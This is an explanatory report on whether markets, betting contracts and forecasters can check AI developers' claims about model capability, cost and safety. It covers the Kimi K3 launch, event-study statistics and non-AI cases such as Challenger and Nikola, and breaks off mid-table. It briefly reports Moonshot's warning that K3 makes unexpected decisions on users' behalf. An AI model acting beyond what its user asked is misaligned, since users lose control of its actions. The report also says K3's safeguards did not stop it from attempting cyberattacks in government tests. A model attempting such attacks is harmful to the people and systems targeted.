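# Can markets and bettors audit official claims about AI capabilities and safety?

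## What developers claim, and what markets and forecasters can say about it

When an AI developer releases a model, it usually publishes official claims about how the model scored on standard tests, how it compares with rivals, what it cost to build or costs to run, and how safe it is. The companies making these claims have products to sell and investors to satisfy. People with money or reputation at stake respond, some within minutes. Traders buy and sell shares, bonds and betting contracts, and forecasters post probabilities. Economists have long treated prices as a way of pooling what many people know. Whether prices can expose an official claim that overstates the facts is a newer question, and the record on it is short.

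On 16 July 2026, the Chinese developer Moonshot AI launched a language model called Kimi K3. In its announcement, *Kimi K3* (2026), the company conceded that the model trailed Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, but claimed that it consistently outperformed the other models tested. Moonshot had no listed shares, so the market reaction appeared in its competitors' prices. The next day in Hong Kong, shares in the developer Zhipu closed down 28.49% and those in its rival MiniMax closed down 15.62%, according to TechWeb's *智谱跌超28% MiniMax跌超15%* (2026). Measured from the close on 15 July, the losses were 35.1% and 17.1%, according to *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* by the Bank of Italy economist Taboga (2026). Futures tied to the value of Anthropic and OpenAI, both then private, fell by 1.8% and 5.0%.

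Almost immediately, the independent testing firm Artificial Analysis gave K3 a score of 57 on its Intelligence Index, a composite of reasoning, coding and knowledge tests. K3 ranked behind Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol and about level with the older Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. The technology site The Decoder judged this result largely in line with Moonshot's account. "Consistently outperforming" was a slight overstatement, and Moonshot's own results table shows Opus 4.8 ahead on some tests. But the main claim held up, and prices had already moved in line with it.

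However, Taboga warns that the same few days also brought company earnings, a wider fall in semiconductor shares and a re-escalation of the war between the United States and Iran, and does not try to separate the effect of the release from the rest. Zhipu's share price also reflects its prospects against a new competitor, so it shows investors' judgement of Moonshot's test scores only indirectly.

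### Four kinds of official claim

The simplest official claim is about absolute capability and takes the form of a score on a benchmark, which is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. The developer typically runs the test, chooses the settings and publishes the result in a launch post or technical report. A high score gets a model onto buyers' shortlists and helps to justify its price. Developers can choose settings that raise the score, though sometimes only slightly. Moonshot reported 67.5 for K3 on the programming benchmark DeepSWE using its own agent software, and disclosed in a footnote that the model got 67.3 with the official leaderboard's software. Several other scores came from Moonshot's internal benchmarks, which are much harder for an outsider to check.

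Whether a model is "the best model" or "the best open model" depends on its rivals and on who does the ranking. Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026) reported that developers preferred K3 to every leading American model for front-end coding in blind comparisons run by the evaluator Arena. K3 came first in about seven of the 35 tests in Moonshot's table. Taboga places it third on the Artificial Analysis index, while The Decoder places it fourth. Claims of rank are the easiest to turn into bets because outside leaderboards supply many of the ranks that developers announce. A high rank brings attention and capital. Taboga notes that within days of the launch, Moonshot was reportedly seeking a Hong Kong listing at a valuation of about $30 billion.

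Anyone can measure what a model costs to use, but the developer holds the accounts that show what it cost to train. K3's listed price per unit of output text was half that of GPT-5.6 Sol, but K3 produced much more text per answer, so Artificial Analysis paid only 29% less to run its whole index on K3 ($2,437 against $3,443). Moonshot claimed that K3's design made it about 2.5 times as efficient as its predecessor at turning computing power into capability. The Chinese developer DeepSeek said it spent $5.576 million training the base model behind its R1 system, which was released in January 2025. That figure left out earlier research and trial runs, and analysts later questioned DeepSeek's cost claims. A low cost figure attracts customers, reflects well on the developer's engineers, and can unsettle competitors' investors.

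Safety claims describe how much risk a model poses, how strong its safeguards are and whether it is ready for release. Developers make them in system cards (documents released with a model that report test results and risk judgements), risk reports and executives' interviews. Reassuring claims let a launch go ahead on schedule and calm regulators and corporate customers. Developers can also have an incentive to make alarming claims, because describing a model as dangerous makes it sound powerful.

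Sometimes a developer makes no claim about a safety risk. In its launch post for K3, Moonshot warned customers of the model's "excessive proactiveness", a tendency to make unexpected decisions on the user's behalf, but gave no rating for misuse. A week later, the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, both government bodies, filled part of this gap with *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting cyberattacks in their tests. In a simulated break-in to a corporate network, it completed an average of 17 of 32 steps, compared with 28.5 for the most capable American models. Moonshot had claimed nothing about hacking, so these results don't refute it, and nobody could have bet against its word on the subject.

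### The instruments

A prediction market is an exchange for contracts that pay a fixed sum if a stated event happens. The best known are Polymarket, which runs on cryptocurrency, and Kalshi, a regulated American exchange. If a contract that pays $1 trades at 68 cents, traders as a group put the chance of the event at roughly 68%, which is called the implied probability. A typical example is Polymarket's *What will Anthropic's IPO valuation be?*, which opened in August 2026 with eight possible answers. By early November, people had traded only $319,365 on it, and the favourite, at 66%, was a valuation between $1.50 trillion and $1.75 trillion.

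Every such contract needs a resolution source, which is the page, ranking or authority used to decide whether it pays. Manifold works in much the same way but with play money, so its users risk their reputation and pride. Metaculus is a forecasting platform where people submit probabilities. The site combines these and scores each forecaster once the answer is known, and usually no money changes hands.

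Stock and bond markets are older and far larger than prediction markets, but nobody designed them for questions about AI models. A share price reflects everything investors expect a company to earn. A bond is a loan that investors can trade. Its yield, the return to someone who buys it today, moves with the borrower's perceived chance of default and with expectations about growth and interest rates. A model release can move share prices or bond yields, but so can other news that day.

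Some cryptocurrency exchanges offer pre-IPO futures, contracts whose price follows what traders think an unlisted company is worth. Taboga cautions that thin trading and an unusual mix of participants may limit how informative these prices are. Estimates of the losses after the K3 release give that caution some support. In *Moonshot is creating new winners and losers in the AI trade* (2026), Tony Sycamore, an analyst at the broker IG, put the loss in estimated value at the two unlisted American firms at $314 billion. The falls that Taboga recorded come to around $70 billion if each firm was worth about a trillion dollars. The two figures may cover different days or different markets, but a gap that wide would still be hard to imagine for a listed share.

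### Which developers have a share price

The list changed a good deal during 2026.

| Developer | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | Listed on Nasdaq since 19 November 2026 |
| Zhipu, MiniMax | Listed in Hong Kong |
| SpaceX, owner of the developer xAI | Listed since June 2026 |
| Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft | Listed; AI models are one part of a much larger business |
| Alibaba, Tencent, Xiaomi | Listed; AI models are one part of a much larger business |
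| OpenAI | Private; aims to list in the first half of 2027 |
| Moonshot AI, StepFun | Private when last reported, in August 2026, and preparing to list in Hong Kong |

Anthropic trades on Nasdaq under the ticker ANT (Revell, 2026, *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO*). It raised $81.3 billion, passing the $75 billion SpaceX raised in June to become the largest share offering in history, according to CBS News (2026, *Anthropic set for Nasdaq trading debut after completing largest IPO in history*). OpenAI filed confidentially for an IPO in June (Wehner, 2026, *OpenAI signals potential stock market debut while weighing private-company advantages*). In September its chief executive, Sam Altman, ruled out a listing in 2026, citing the work that safety and alignment would require (Ma, 2026, *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year*). OpenAI has delayed the IPO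 to the first half of 2027, according to EconoTimes (2026, *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues*).

Anthropic and OpenAI made many of the most closely watched claims, nearly all of them while they had no publicly traded shares. Anthropic's shares have traded for only about two weeks. Evidence about earlier releases has to come from betting contracts, thinly traded futures or other companies' shares. Amazon and Alphabet own stakes in Anthropic, and Amazon and Microsoft own stakes in OpenAI, but those stakes are small parts of very large companies. DeepSeek had no listed shares in January 2025 either, and the best-known reaction to its cost claim was a 17% fall in the share price of the chipmaker Nvidia. The share prices of Zhipu and MiniMax provide the cleanest tests available, because both companies do little besides build and sell models.

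### Why a stake is informative, and why it is not an audit

Market prices are worth examining because they can reveal beliefs that people would not state in public. An analyst who repeats a developer's benchmark table loses little if the table turns out to be misleading, and an employee with doubts has good reasons to keep quiet. A trader who is wrong loses money, and one who knows better than the crowd can profit without speaking publicly. OpenAI's fundraising is an example. The company sought up to $30 billion in September at a valuation of at least $1.4 trillion, but by 1 December it had cut its targets to $20 billion and $1.25 trillion because, EconoTimes reported, investor interest fell short. Investors who decline to buy at a given price reveal a view of the company that they might never put in writing.

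Share prices reflect investors' view of the whole investment, and the truth of any particular claim is only one part of that. Zhipu released GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026 and claimed better scores than its predecessor on several tests. Within days, its shares fell about 17% in a single morning. The Yicai article *港股“大模型双雄”股价下跌，稀缺性溢价正加速瓦解* (吕, 2026) attributes the fall to disappointed hopes for a larger flagship model, pressure on prices from competitors, and upcoming half-year results, not to inflated scores. Goldman Sachs called the model a major leap for Chinese AI and kept its neutral rating on the stock. It would therefore be a mistake to read the fall as a sign that investors doubted the benchmark scores. Nor would a rise show that investors believed them, because a trader who suspects that a score is inflated may still buy, expecting everyone else to believe it.

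An audit needs a defined claim, evidence that does not come from the claimant, and a verdict that other people can check. The government test of K3 comes fairly close. The testers set the model 41 tasks based on known flaws in the software behind the Chrome browser and published how often it took full control of the target. K3 never did, while the most capable models averaged 20 out of 41. The testers called the work preliminary because their overall estimate of K3's hacking ability rested on that one benchmark. Zhipu's 28% share price fall on 17 July meets none of these conditions. The price responded to several pieces of news at once, many traders had probably read little beyond Moonshot's announcement and the press coverage of it, and there is no rule for translating a fall of that size into "true" or "false".

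A betting contract can do better on definition and verdict because somebody has to write down what counts, but the result then depends heavily on the wording. Anthropic's shares opened at $111.50 against an offer price of $83, briefly valuing the company at more than $2 trillion (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut*). The offer price valued it at roughly $1.5 trillion. In early November, Polymarket's traders had put the answer that covers the opening valuation at 7% or less, while the offer valuation was at the lower edge of their favourite. The contract's rules determine which valuation counts. Independence is harder to write into a contract. A contract that pays according to a leaderboard is only as independent as the leaderboard, and a trader who has read only the launch post adds no new evidence, however large the bet.

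### Scoring a price against later evidence

Prices could still serve as an early warning that helps an auditor decide where to look first. Their track record would show whether they do, and keeping one requires a fixed way to score each case. This report uses independent evaluation, a test of the model by a body other than its developer. An official claim counts as overstated if such a test later shows that it was stronger than the facts.

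| | Price moves against the claim before independent evidence is public | Price moves as if the claim were true, or does not move against it |
|---|---|---|
| Claim later proves overstated | Early detection | Wrong acceptance |
| Later evidence supports the claim | False alarm | Correct acceptance |

Suppose a developer announces a score of 80% and an outside laboratory later gets 60%. If the price of a contract on the model's ranking fell between the two announcements, that counts as early detection. If the price rose or did not change, it counts as wrong acceptance. If the laboratory had confirmed the 80%, the same fall would have been a false alarm. A price that falls only after the laboratory publishes does not count as detection, because traders are then reacting to the audit.

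K3 is a case of correct acceptance, but it is little evidence of the traders' skill, because someone who believed every press release would also have been right. Traders also had almost no time to anticipate independent results, since Moonshot's launch post already included scores from Artificial Analysis on two benchmarks. Many claims about training costs raise the opposite problem, because if no outsider ever gets to check the figure, the market price can never be scored for accuracy.

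## How a price change becomes evidence about a claim

The price before an announcement already reflects what traders expect it to contain. Traders read leaks, extrapolate from earlier models and know roughly how each developer tends to describe its products. The announcement gives them a new reason to trade only where it differs from what they expected. Andrews and Farboodi (2025), in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, a study of bond prices around AI releases, state this formally. Over a short window, the change in an asset's price is approximately the change in what investors expect the asset to pay, discounted for time and risk.

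A true claim can lower a price. Suppose traders expect a new model to score 85% on a benchmark, and the developer announces 80%, which outside testers later confirm. The developer's shares fall even though nobody doubted the figure. An exaggerated claim can also leave a price unchanged. If traders expect a true score of 75% and know that this developer usually adds about five points, they learn nothing new from an announcement of 80%. An observer who judged only by price movement would conclude that the traders had accepted the false figure, when they had correctly discounted it. With a betting contract, the observer can also check the implied probability, which a share price doesn't provide.

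Partial anticipation also distorts the size of a price reaction. If first place on a ranking would add 5% to a company's value and traders put the chance at 80%, the share price already includes 4 of those 5 percentage points. Success then adds 1 point, and failure removes 4. A small rise after a successful launch may only mean that traders expected it.

Researchers who study company earnings can measure expectations directly, because analysts publish forecasts. MacKinlay's survey of the standard method, *Event Studies in Economics and Finance* (1997), compares 600 quarterly earnings announcements by 30 large American companies with the average forecast for each. Earnings more than 2.5% above the forecast counted as good news, earnings more than 2.5% below it as bad news, and the rest as no news. A record profit could therefore count as bad news. Few benchmark scores have such forecasts.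 Andrews and Farboodi used a rough substitute, the shift in Metaculus users' forecast of when general AI would arrive.

### From a contract price to odds

For a betting contract, Bayes' rule shows how much the news has changed the picture. The rule is simplest in terms of odds, the chance that an event happens divided by the chance that it does not. A price of 0.75 corresponds to odds of 0.75 ÷ 0.25, or 3 to 1. The rule is then:

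odds after the news = odds before the news × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the chance of seeing the news if the event is going to happen, divided by the chance of seeing it if the event is not. Suppose a contract on a new model reaching first place on a leaderboard falls from 0.75 to 0.15 after some news. The odds fall from 3 to 0.15 ÷ 0.85, or about 0.18, which is a factor of 17. Traders behaved as if the news was 17 times as likely if the model was going to miss first place as if it was going to reach it.

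Price changes of the same size in cents can reflect evidence of very different strength. A fall from 50 to 40 cents divides the odds by 1.5, while a fall from 12 to 2 cents divides them by about 6.7, which takes much stronger evidence.

The event in the contract is usually not the claim itself, so a further step is necessary. The chance of first place is an average over two possibilities:

price = (chance of first place if the claim is accurate × chance that it is accurate) + (chance of first place if it is overstated × chance that it is overstated)

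Suppose the model has a 90% chance of first place if the claim is accurate and a 10% chance if it is overstated. A price of 0.75 then implies an 81% chance that the claim is accurate, and a price of 0.15 implies about 6%. But if the model would have a 60% chance of first place even with an overstated claim, because its rivals are weak, doubts about the claim could not push the price below 0.60. A fall to 0.15 would have to come from something else, such as a stronger model from a competitor. Nobody observes these conditional chances, so anyone who uses a ranking contract to judge a claim has to assume them.

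### Whose belief a contract price measures

Traders hold different beliefs, though we have so far treated the price as a single probability they all share. Economists have argued about what we can infer from a price when beliefs differ. Manski (2006), in *Interpreting the Predictions of Prediction Markets*, considered traders who have limited budgets, care only about expected profit and are each too small to move the price. Such a trader spends the whole budget on "yes" if the price looks too low and on "no" if it looks too high.

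At a price of 33 cents, a dollar buys about three "yes" contracts or one and a half "no" contracts. Every "yes" needs a matching "no", so the market balances only when twice as much money backs "no" as "yes". In general, the price equals the share of the money held by traders who think the event is more likely than the price implies. At 33 cents, those traders hold a third of the money, but the price doesn't show how much more likely they think the event is.

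At a price p, the average belief can therefore lie anywhere between p² and 2p − p². It is close to p² if everyone on the "no" side is certain that the event will not happen and everyone on the "yes" side puts its chance just above p. It is close to 2p − p² if the "no" side puts the chance just below p and the "yes" side is certain that the event will happen. A price of 0.75 is compatible with average beliefs from 0.56 to 0.94, and a price of 0.15 with averages from 0.02 to 0.28. These ranges do not overlap, so average belief in the leaderboard example must have fallen. But the odds implied by average belief could have fallen by a factor of anywhere from about 3 to about 650, not necessarily by a factor of 17. After a smaller price drop, from 0.75 to 0.60, the ranges overlap, and average belief could even have risen.

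Wolfers and Zitzewitz (2006), in *Interpreting Prediction Market Prices as Probabilities*, replied that these traders are unrealistically reckless. They modelled cautious traders instead, for whom an extra dollar matters less the richer they are (economists call the version they used log utility). Each of these traders buys:

contracts = wealth × (belief − price) ÷ (price × (1 − price))

A negative number means selling. Trades now grow in proportion to the trader's disagreement with the price, so a trader who thinks the price is far off has more influence than one who thinks it is slightly off. Purchases and sales cancel exactly when the price equals the average belief. If richer traders hold different beliefs from poorer ones, the price equals the average belief weighted by wealth.

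Under other attitudes to risk, the price can differ from the average belief, but usually not by much. When Wolfers and Zitzewitz modeled traders whose beliefs spanned ten percentage points, prices typically stayed within one point of the average belief. The gap grew when traders disagreed more widely and when the event was close to certain or impossible. Wolfers and Zitzewitz called Manski's case a worst-case scenario.

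Their field evidence supports the same conclusion, but indirectly. On the eve of the 2004 American presidential election, a contract on George W. Bush's re-election traded at 55 cents, and polls found that about 62% of the public thought Bush the likelier winner. From those two figures, they estimated that people on average gave Bush a 54% to 59% chance of winning, across a range of assumptions about traders' caution and the spread of opinion. They also compared betting prices on American football games with forecasts from a contest that drew about 1,320 players per game, and found that prices stayed close to the average forecast. In both tests, however, the people polled or making forecasts were not the people setting the prices.

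The disagreement narrowed when Manski accepted that log utility makes the price equal the budget-weighted average belief, though he concluded that in general a price depends on beliefs, budgets and attitudes to risk together. Marginal Revolution's *More on what Prediction Markets Mean* (2004) had already questioned whether this mattered, arguing that the case for these markets was always that prices predict events well, whatever they reveal about average opinion. That is a good reply when the question is whether a price anticipated an independent evaluation, because the traders' average opinion plays no part in the scoring. The debate matters more when someone uses a likelihood ratio to measure the strength of the evidence, because "divided by 17" is exact only under log utility and is least reliable for long shots and near-certainties.

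### The abnormal return of a share

Share prices take more work to interpret, because they also respond to unrelated news. An event study compares how a price moved around a dated event with how it would be expected to move without that event. The first published example may be James Dolley's 1933 study of stock splits, in which a company divides each share into several cheaper ones. Dolley counted 57 price rises and 26 falls among 95 splits. Later researchers removed general market movements from the price changes. According to MacKinlay, the method took essentially its present form in two studies in the late 1960s, one by Ray Ball and Philip Brown on earnings and one by Eugene Fama, Lawrence Fisher, Michael Jensen and Richard Roll (1969) on splits.

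The usual starting point is the market model, which describes a share's normal behaviour on any day:

share return = α + β × market return + noise

Here α (alpha) is the share's average return when the market is flat, and β (beta) measures how strongly the share moves with the market. Researchers estimate both from an earlier period, often 120 or 250 trading days, which ends before the event so that the event cannot affect the estimate of what is normal. The part of the return that the model does not explain is the abnormal return:

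abnormal return = actual return − (α + β × market return)

Suppose a developer's shares have a beta of 1.1 and an alpha close to zero. On the day of a launch, the shares fall 7.7% while the market falls 0.5%. The model predicts a fall of 0.55%, so the abnormal return is −7.15%. If the noise has a standard deviation of 1.9% on an ordinary day, the abnormal fall is 3.8 standard deviations. If the noise were normally distributed, a movement that large in either direction would occur about once in 6,000 days. Real share returns are extreme more often than a normal distribution predicts, so the exact figure is not very reliable, but the day was clearly unusual for this company.

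When a reaction may take several days, researchers add up the daily abnormal returns to get the cumulative abnormal return. The noise in that total grows with the square root of the number of days. If the same share has an abnormal return of −1% the next day, the two-day total is −8.15%, but the standard deviation rises to 2.7%, so the result falls from 3.8 standard deviations from zero to 3.0.

One event is weak evidence, so most studies average the cumulative abnormal return over many events. For N unrelated events, each measured over L days with daily noise σ, the test statistic is:

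θ = average cumulative abnormal return ÷ (σ × √(L ÷ N))

If the events had no effect, θ would lie between −1.96 and 1.96 about 95% of the time. Researchers using the usual 5% level therefore infer an effect when θ falls outside that range. In the sample of 600 earnings announcements, MacKinlay found an average abnormal return of 0.97% on the day of good news (θ = 9.3) and −0.68% on the day of bad news (θ = −6.9). Announcements in line with forecasts produced almost no reaction. Prices respond reliably to surprises, at least when the surprise is an earnings figure that investors know how to interpret.

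### How large an exaggeration has to be

An event study can easily miss a real effect. Its power is the chance that it detects an effect of a given size. For an 80% chance at the 5% level, the number of events required is roughly:

events = ((1.96 + 0.84) × noise ÷ effect)²

The 1.96 is the threshold for θ, and the 0.84 sets the chance of crossing it at 80%. Suppose that traders recognize a certain kind of exaggeration and that each instance lowers the developer's value by 1%. With daily noise of 1.9%, the formula gives 28.3, so a researcher needs about 29 comparable events. MacKinlay's figures are similar: with a 1% effect and 2% noise, 30 events give a 78% chance of detection. A single event gives an 8% chance, only slightly above the 5% expected from chance alone.

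Because the formula squares the ratio, the number of events needed rises quickly. A window of several days brings noise of roughly 4%, which cuts the chance of detecting the effect with 30 events to 28% and raises the number needed for a 78% chance to 120. Detection is even harder at large companies. If AI models account for a tenth of a company's value, an exaggeration that costs 1% of the AI business costs shareholders 0.1%, and the number of events needed rises to more than 2,800. A single launch has an 80% chance of revealing an effect only if the effect is worth at least about 5.3% of the company.

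There are few events by comparison. Andrews and Farboodi counted 30 dates of major releases by Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI between November 2022 and December 2025. Six of the releases came from Google, the only one of the four with publicly traded shares (through its parent, Alphabet) in those years. Not every release would involve an overstated claim, and a researcher would need independent evaluations to identify the ones that did before pooling them. Such a study could show whether prices tend to fall when developers exaggerate, but it could not show whether a developer exaggerated in a particular case unless the effect on the price was very large.

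### Other explanations for the same price change

Even a large and statistically convincing price change may have nothing to do with the claim, or may start before anyone makes it. Information about AI models often leaks. Andrews and Farboodi note that the evaluation group METR received a version of OpenAI's GPT-4.5 seven days before the public did, and that government institutes in the United States and Britain tested OpenAI's o1 before its release. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (Björkegren 2026) notes that the price of a Polymarket contract on GPT-5's release date began to rise four days before the launch. Prices also move early on ordinary company news. In MacKinlay's sample, companies with good news had abnormal returns of 1.0% over the 20 trading days before their announcements, about as much as on the day itself, so a researcher who looked only at that day would have missed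 about half of the total.

A price can also fall before a launch because a tester's poor results have leaked. The fall gives outsiders a useful signal of an independent evaluation's results slightly before they are published, but it does not show that traders can spot an exaggeration by themselves.

Reactions can also come late. DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025, but the fall in Nvidia's shares that commentators attributed to it came on 27 January. A study confined to the release date would have missed the fall, and so would the two-day window that MacKinlay recommends when the exact date is uncertain. Andrews and Farboodi use a window that runs from 30 trading days before a release to 30 days after, which is long enough to catch such a delay. But for a single share with daily noise of 1.9%, returns over that window have a standard deviation of about 15%, which would hide all but the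 largest reactions.

Wider windows also include more unrelated news. The market model removes such news only to the extent that it moves the whole market. It would not remove the effect of a company's own half-year results, or most of the effect of a bad week for chipmakers, and both kinds of news arrived around the launch of Kimi K3. A researcher can subtract the return of an industry index instead of the general market's return, and MacKinlay suggests industry factors when all the companies belong to one industry. But a major AI launch moves the whole industry, so this also removes part of the reaction the researcher wants to measure. Averaging over many events also helps, because unrelated news tends to cancel out if it does not systematically coincide with the releases.

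Averaging works best when events are well separated, and AI releases no longer are. Sixteen of the 30 release dates that Andrews and Farboodi studied fell in 2025. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.1 on 5 August of that year and OpenAI released GPT-5 two days later. xAI's Grok 4.1 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro came out on consecutive days in November. A price change in such a week belongs to both releases, and treating them as two independent events counts the same evidence twice. Following Björkegren, they used a regression that treats each day's price change as the sum of contributions from every release whose window includes that day:

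change on day t = sum, over all releases with day t in their window, of the typical effect at that distance from the release + noise

With enough releases at different spacings, the regression can estimate the typical effect at each distance from a release, such as two days after. It assumes that effects add up and that every release has the same kind of effect. The second assumption is doubtful. When Björkegren added models that anyone can download to a sample of mostly closed ones, the average response of bond yields fell to roughly zero, because yields had moved in opposite directions around the two kinds of release. Pooling launches with sound claims and launches with inflated ones could hide a reaction in the same way.

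More data cannot remove the last difficulty, which is that researchers need a model of normal returns to call a return abnormal, and a surprising result may mean that the model is wrong. Economists call this the joint-hypothesis problem. Fama (1991) concluded in *Efficient Capital Markets* that market efficiency, the idea that prices fully reflect available information, "per se is not testable", because every test of it also tests a model of what prices should be. Even permutation and time-shift tests, which compare real release dates with artificial ones, require assumptions about how releases are timed or how prices normally behave.

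Fama thought event studies come closest to avoiding the problem, and a short window helps. If a model misjudges a share's normal return by five percentage points a year, the error is about 0.02% on a single day, which is trivial beside noise of 1.9%. Over 30 trading days it grows to 0.6%, more than half of the 1% effect in the power calculation. A researcher who uses a long window to allow for leakage and slow reactions therefore depends more on the model of normal returns.

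Reading a betting contract's price as a judgment on a claim also requires assumptions about how cautious traders are and how closely the claim is tied to the event. But each contract eventually settles on whether the event happened, so prices can be checked against outcomes without a theory of what they should have been. Given enough contracts that traded at 15 cents, anyone can count how many paid out and compare the result with 15%. Share prices can't be checked this way, because shares don't pay out based on whether a benchmark score was honest.

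## The record outside AI: company announcements and scientific findings

Sometimes a later investigation shows whether investors priced a company's shares correctly. The best-known case is the explosion of the space shuttle Challenger at 11:39 a.m. on 28 January 1986. Four listed companies were the main contractors. Rockwell built the shuttle and its main engines, Lockheed managed ground support, Martin Marietta made the external fuel tank, and Morton Thiokol made the solid-fuel booster rockets. At first nobody could say publicly which part had failed.

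*The complexity of price discovery in an efficient market* (Maloney and Mulherin, 2003) reconstructs that day's trading. The news reached the Dow Jones wire at 11:47. Five minutes later, the New York Stock Exchange halted trading in Morton Thiokol because sellers far outnumbered buyers. When trading resumed, the shares were down 6%, and they closed down 11.86%, more than six standard deviations from a normal day. The other three companies' shares fell 5% to 9% within half an hour but closed only 2% to 3% down. Two weeks later, the physicist Richard Feynman showed publicly that the seals in Thiokol's boosters lost their resilience in the cold. A presidential commission blamed the seals in June.

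Thiokol also depended more on the space programme than the others, which could explain a larger fall. NASA accounted for 18% of its sales, compared with 9% to 12% for the other three. Maloney and Mulherin calculated that this difference would justify a fall of about 4.5%, well short of 12%. A contributor to Crooked Timber's *Crowds and market caps* (2005) accepted that dependence might explain part of the gap, but pointed out that Thiokol also made airbags, salt and chemicals. Blose, Bornkamp and colleagues (1996), in *Catastrophic events, contagion, and stock market efficiency*, also found that traders singled out Thiokol, but that it took them days rather than minutes.

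The fall reduced Thiokol's market value by about $200 million, and Maloney and Mulherin estimated that the disaster eventually cost the company about the same amount. The match is less impressive than it looks, because nearly three-quarters of their estimate is profit that Thiokol might have made on a later NASA contract if it hadn't withdrawn its bid.

No one has explained how traders knew. Maloney and Mulherin found no reported sales by Thiokol insiders that day, although the engineers who knew about the seals did not have to report their trades. Together, everyone who sold Thiokol shares between the explosion and the halt avoided at most $113,575 in losses. A trader who bought the other three companies' shares as they fell and sold at the close would have made 0.53%, less than the 1.13% rise in the Dow Jones index. Floor traders may have inferred the answer from early sell orders and telephone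 calls, but Maloney and Mulherin could not trace the information to anyone.

With only four suspects, a random guess would have been right a quarter of the time, and people retell the story because the traders were right. Traders did worse before the explosion. NASA and Thiokol had known about the problem with the seals for at least a year, and Thiokol's engineers recommended postponing the launch that morning. But Maloney and Mulherin found no unusual trading in Thiokol on earlier launch days and no unusual volume of bets against it, and its price rose slightly just before the launch. If launching amounted to an official claim that the boosters were safe, traders wrongly accepted that claim until the explosion. They identified the culprit months before the commission did, but only after a public failure had given them a reason to look for one.

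### Promised products, new names and a fraud

Companies often announce products long before they can deliver them. Such a preannouncement resembles a developer's claim about a new model, because investors have to judge it before they can test the product. The thesis *The effect of preannouncements and announcements on the value of the firm* found no significant share-price reaction to preannouncements on average. Preannouncements with detailed information earned excess returns, but the statistical evidence was weak.

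A study of car makers by Talay, Akdeniz and Kirca suggests why detail might matter. According to MSUToday (2017), they concluded that managers should treat investors' reactions as a guide to a product's future performance only under certain conditions. The American Marketing Association's *Scholarly Insights* (2017) says these include a specific announcement, a modest improvement on existing products, a reputable brand and a less competitive market. Specific promises are more credible because the company has more to lose by breaking them. Investors' reactions were therefore most reliable when claims were precise and modest, but many of the claims that most need checking are vague or ambitious.

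Reactions on the day of an announcement also miss whatever investors learn later. Sorescu, Shankar and Kushwaha (2006), in *New Product Preannouncements and Shareholder Value*, used a calendar-time portfolio to study when abnormal returns arise and what determines them. The researcher forms a new portfolio each month from all companies that made a preannouncement within a set period, and measures its abnormal return. Companies whose announcements overlap then count as one portfolio, not as independent events.

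Missed deadlines provide a more direct test. If traders had fully discounted unreliable promises, news of a delay would not have affected the share price. Hendricks and Singhal (1997) studied 101 companies that missed their product introduction dates and found that announcing the delay cut their market value by an average of 5.25%, or $119.3 million in 1991 dollars. Traders had therefore given the original dates some weight. This does not show that they were gullible, because the sample includes only companies that missed their dates, and trusting a date is reasonable if most companies meet theirs.

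Some companies announce software that they may never deliver, known as vaporware. The intended audience may be competitors rather than investors. *Vaporware, Suddenware, and Trueware* models an established company whose announcements can influence whether a competitor develops a rival product. In one version, the company's real plans may leak, and the competitor has to choose between waiting to learn them and starting work immediately. An empty announcement can therefore benefit the company even if its shareholders know it is empty, so a rise in its share price would not show that they believed the promise.

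In the late 1990s, traders bid up the shares of companies that changed their names to internet-style ones, often by adding ".com", although a new name claimed almost nothing about the business. *A Rose.com by Any Other Name* (Cooper, Dimitrov and Rau, 2001) found that these shares earned abnormal returns of about 74% over the ten days around the announcement. The gain was similar whether or not a company did much business on the internet, and it did not reverse soon afterwards. Rau explains in *Name Changes* that academics regard a new name as essentially cosmetic, but that investors in hot markets buy companies with even a vague connection to the fashionable industry. This was wrong acceptance on a large scale, even if some buyers only hoped to resell at a higher price.

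Private investors, stock-market traders and short sellers all had a chance to catch the same false claim by the truck maker Nikola. (Short sellers borrow shares and sell them, hoping to buy them back more cheaply.) In 2016 Nikola's founder, Trevor Milton, presented a prototype as a working truck, although it could not drive under its own power. A 2018 promotional video showed it moving along a road, but the company had let it roll down a slope. Private investors still valued Nikola at about $3 billion in 2019. Its shares began trading on Nasdaq in June 2020, and within days its market value reached nearly $30 billion, about the same as Ford's.

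That month, Bloomberg reported that the prototype had lacked parts it needed to drive. The shares still jumped about 40% in one day in September, when General Motors agreed to take a stake. Two days later, the short seller Hindenburg Research published a long report on Nikola's claims, including the truth about the video, and the shares lost about a quarter of their value in two days. A jury convicted Milton of fraud in 2022, and President Trump pardoned him in 2025.

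Both the private valuation and the listed price were wrong acceptances. The large fall came only after Hindenburg published its evidence. But the listed shares gave Hindenburg a way to profit from investigating. While Nikola was private, a sceptic had no practical way to bet against it, and the investors who had been persuaded to buy set its valuation.

### Bets on whether findings replicate

Scientific publishing is a closer parallel to claims about AI models. Researchers publish a result they want others to believe, and sometimes a separate team repeats the experiment, usually with more participants. If the effect appears again, the finding has replicated. Unlike a share, a contract on whether a finding will replicate is a bet on the claim itself.

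For *Using prediction markets to estimate the reproducibility of scientific research* (2015), Dreber, Pfeiffer and colleagues opened markets on 44 psychology findings that a large project was about to retest. Each contract paid $1 if the new experiment produced a statistically significant effect in the same direction as the original (with one exception, where the original study had found no effect). The traders were psychologists, from graduate students to professors, and each received $100 to trade with. They could not bet on replications they were helping to run. Before trading began, they estimated in a survey how likely each finding was to replicate.

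The markets ran for two weeks, with 18 to 40 active traders in each. Researchers completed 41 of the replications, and 16 succeeded. Counting a final price above 50% as a prediction of success, the markets were right for 29 of the 41 (71%), while the average survey answer was right for 23 of 40 (58%). Giving more weight to people who rated themselves as experts lowered the survey's accuracy to 50%. By comparison, someone who bet against every finding without reading the papers would have been right 61% of the time.

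*Predicting replicability* (Gordon, Viganola and colleagues, 2021) combined this project with three later ones. It included survey answers only from people who also traded, so it compares the same people's survey answers and trades.

| Project | Findings | Replicated | Market correct | Survey correct |
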